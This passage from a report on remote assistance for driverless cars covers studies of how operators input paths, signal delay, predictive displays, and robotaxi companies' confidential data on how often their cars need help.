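Remote operators also need a quick way to advise a car. Colley, Westhauser and colleagues compared three ways of guiding cars through simulated motorway road works in *Introducing ROADS* (2025). The 23 participants were 18 to 28 years old and new to remote operation. They drew a path with the mouse, clicked a series of points, or chose from paths that the software suggested. One to four cars requested help at once, and participants had 120 seconds to get them all through.

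Choosing a suggested path worked best. At the normal zoom level, it took at least three inputs per car, compared with seven for clicking points and ten for drawing. Participants found it the least demanding method, and stopped cars waited the shortest time when they used it. With every method, participants left more requests unfinished as the number of simultaneous requests rose, and the increase was steepest when they had to draw the path.

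The number of cars one person can help therefore depends partly on how long each intervention takes. If four requests arrive together and each takes 30 seconds, the last car waits 90 seconds for help. If each takes 10 seconds, it waits 30 seconds. Faster help shortens the queue even if nobody notices problems sooner. However, the best method worked only because the software could already suggest usable paths. If a car could not find a path, the operator would have to use the slower methods, probably in a harder situation.

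### Understanding the scene through a delayed picture

A remote operator who answers a request knows little about the scene at first. The operator has a limited camera view, feels no movement and may have been helping a car in another city a moment earlier, whereas a driver in the car has at least felt it slow down and may have seen the road ahead. Colley and colleagues cite Cummings and colleagues, who argue that taking over a fast car remotely within seconds would be unsafe and that the car should first slow to below 10 mph or pull over. Tesla's limits are consistent with this argument.

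None of these studies timed understanding separately from acting. The times of 41 and 62 seconds cover a whole task, including many clicks, while Waymo's "matter of seconds" covers transmission, review and reply. Even five seconds is a long time on a fast road, because a car travelling at 30 metres a second covers 150 metres in that time.

Signal delay also slows remote intervention, because video takes time to reach the operator and commands take time to travel back. Waymo reports a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. If the delay is the same in both directions, the round trip takes about 300 or 500 milliseconds. The two delays may differ, however. Motional, another robotaxi company, told Senator Markey's staff that its signals took 300 milliseconds to reach the operator and 80 to return.

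In the Tempe crash, even an early chime would have left the operator in the car at most 2.7 seconds to respond. An operator braking remotely would have had at most 2.4 seconds with a 0.3-second delay, or 2.2 seconds with a 0.5-second delay. The delay would have taken up 11% to 19% of the available time, but the time needed to understand the scene is still the larger problem.

Low speed reduces the danger from the delay but does not remove it. At 10 mph, a car travels about 1.3 metres during a 0.3-second delay, then needs roughly the same distance again to stop under hard braking. At 0.4 mph, it travels only 5 centimetres during the delay, so the Tesla operator who hit the parked car may simply have misjudged the gap on the screen.

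Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, and says that neither research nor federal standards have set a limit on delay for remote advice. The companies reply that advice is less sensitive to delay because the car checks the road again before following it. This argument is good when the danger is a moving object that the sensors can detect, but weaker when the operator has misread a sign or signal in an outdated image. Markey's office says such a misreading may have caused the school bus error but offers no evidence.

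### Displays that compensate for the delay

The video a remote driver sees shows where the car was a moment ago, so a predictive display shows where it probably is now. Musicant, Kuperman and Barachman (2025), in *Safety, Efficiency, and Mental Workload of Predictive Display in Simulated Teledriving*, tested one with 29 students in a simulated city. The display drew a black extension of the car to the point it would reach in 150 milliseconds at its current velocity. At 30 mph, this would be about 2 metres ahead.

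Each student drove with a 50-millisecond delay, with a 150-millisecond delay, and with the longer delay plus the predictive display. The longer delay did not significantly worsen their driving. This left little for the display to correct, and it made no significant improvement. Steering and braking were slightly sharper with the longer delay, so a larger experiment might find a small effect.

Predictive displays have helped more when delays were longer. Musicant and colleagues describe an experiment by Brudnak in which a 500-millisecond delay reduced speed by 30% and increased deviation from the intended path by 148%. Adding a predictive display raised speed by 29% and cut deviation by 35%, which left speed about 10% lower and deviation about 60% greater than without any delay. In another study, with delays of only 70 to 150 milliseconds, a predictive display also helped people stay on their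 path, but they drove at 10 km/h on a course with no other road users.

These displays make an intervention more precise by correcting the position of the operator's own car. They do not indicate when to begin the intervention, because they do not forecast when a pedestrian will step out or when the software will need help.

### Missing trends and confidential figures

None of these experiments gave remote supervisors a display of how a vehicle's behaviour was changing over several minutes. The 57 kinds of information that Wolf and colleagues collected from existing interfaces don't include one either. Such displays therefore seem to be rare, though someone may have tested one elsewhere. The closest design is the trend board for unmanned vehicles, but its designers reported no test of it. The timer in Coventry showed how long the current stop had lasted but not whether a vehicle's stops were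 getting longer.

A trend could reveal some problems that trigger no request for help. Suppose cars normally wait 20 seconds at a junction, but after workers move a sign, the waits grow to 30, 45 and then 60 seconds. Each car eventually gets through, so none requests help. A supervisor who saw the waits for the whole fleet could send someone to check the junction or route cars around it before one got stuck. Monitoring trends would not prevent a sudden collision, and busy traffic could cause the same pattern, so the supervisor would again have to decide how much evidence to wait for before acting.

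The companies log their remote sessions, so they have the records needed to test this idea, but all seven refused to tell Markey how often their vehicles receive remote help. Waymo and May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, also withheld as confidential information about crashes and near misses in which remote help played a part, and about internal rules such as the number of vehicles per operator. Motional said it had had no such crash or near miss. It also disclosed that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote sessions in 2022 and about 6% by 2026. Because the total number of sessions is unknown, these percentages do not show how much the need for help has fallen.

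Waymo's staffing is not enough to calculate the rate of help requests either. Its cars drive 4 million miles a week, or about 24,000 an hour. If all 70 agents spent half their time on requests and each request took 30 seconds, they would answer one for every 6 miles driven. If they spent a tenth of their time on requests, they would answer one for every 28 miles. Musicant and colleagues report that Cruise, a former competitor, acknowledged that its cars needed help about every 4 to 5 miles.

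Waymo argues that the number of requests is a poor measure of how well its software drives, because the software resolves most of them before an agent answers. If so, agents receive many requests that turn out not to need an answer, and people in other jobs have responded to similar false alarms by waiting. Waymo assesses its agents on correctness and handling time, which may discourage waiting but could also encourage hasty answers. To find out whether agents wait or rush, researchers would need to know when each request began, when the agent answered, whether the car had already resolved the problem, and whether the advice was right.
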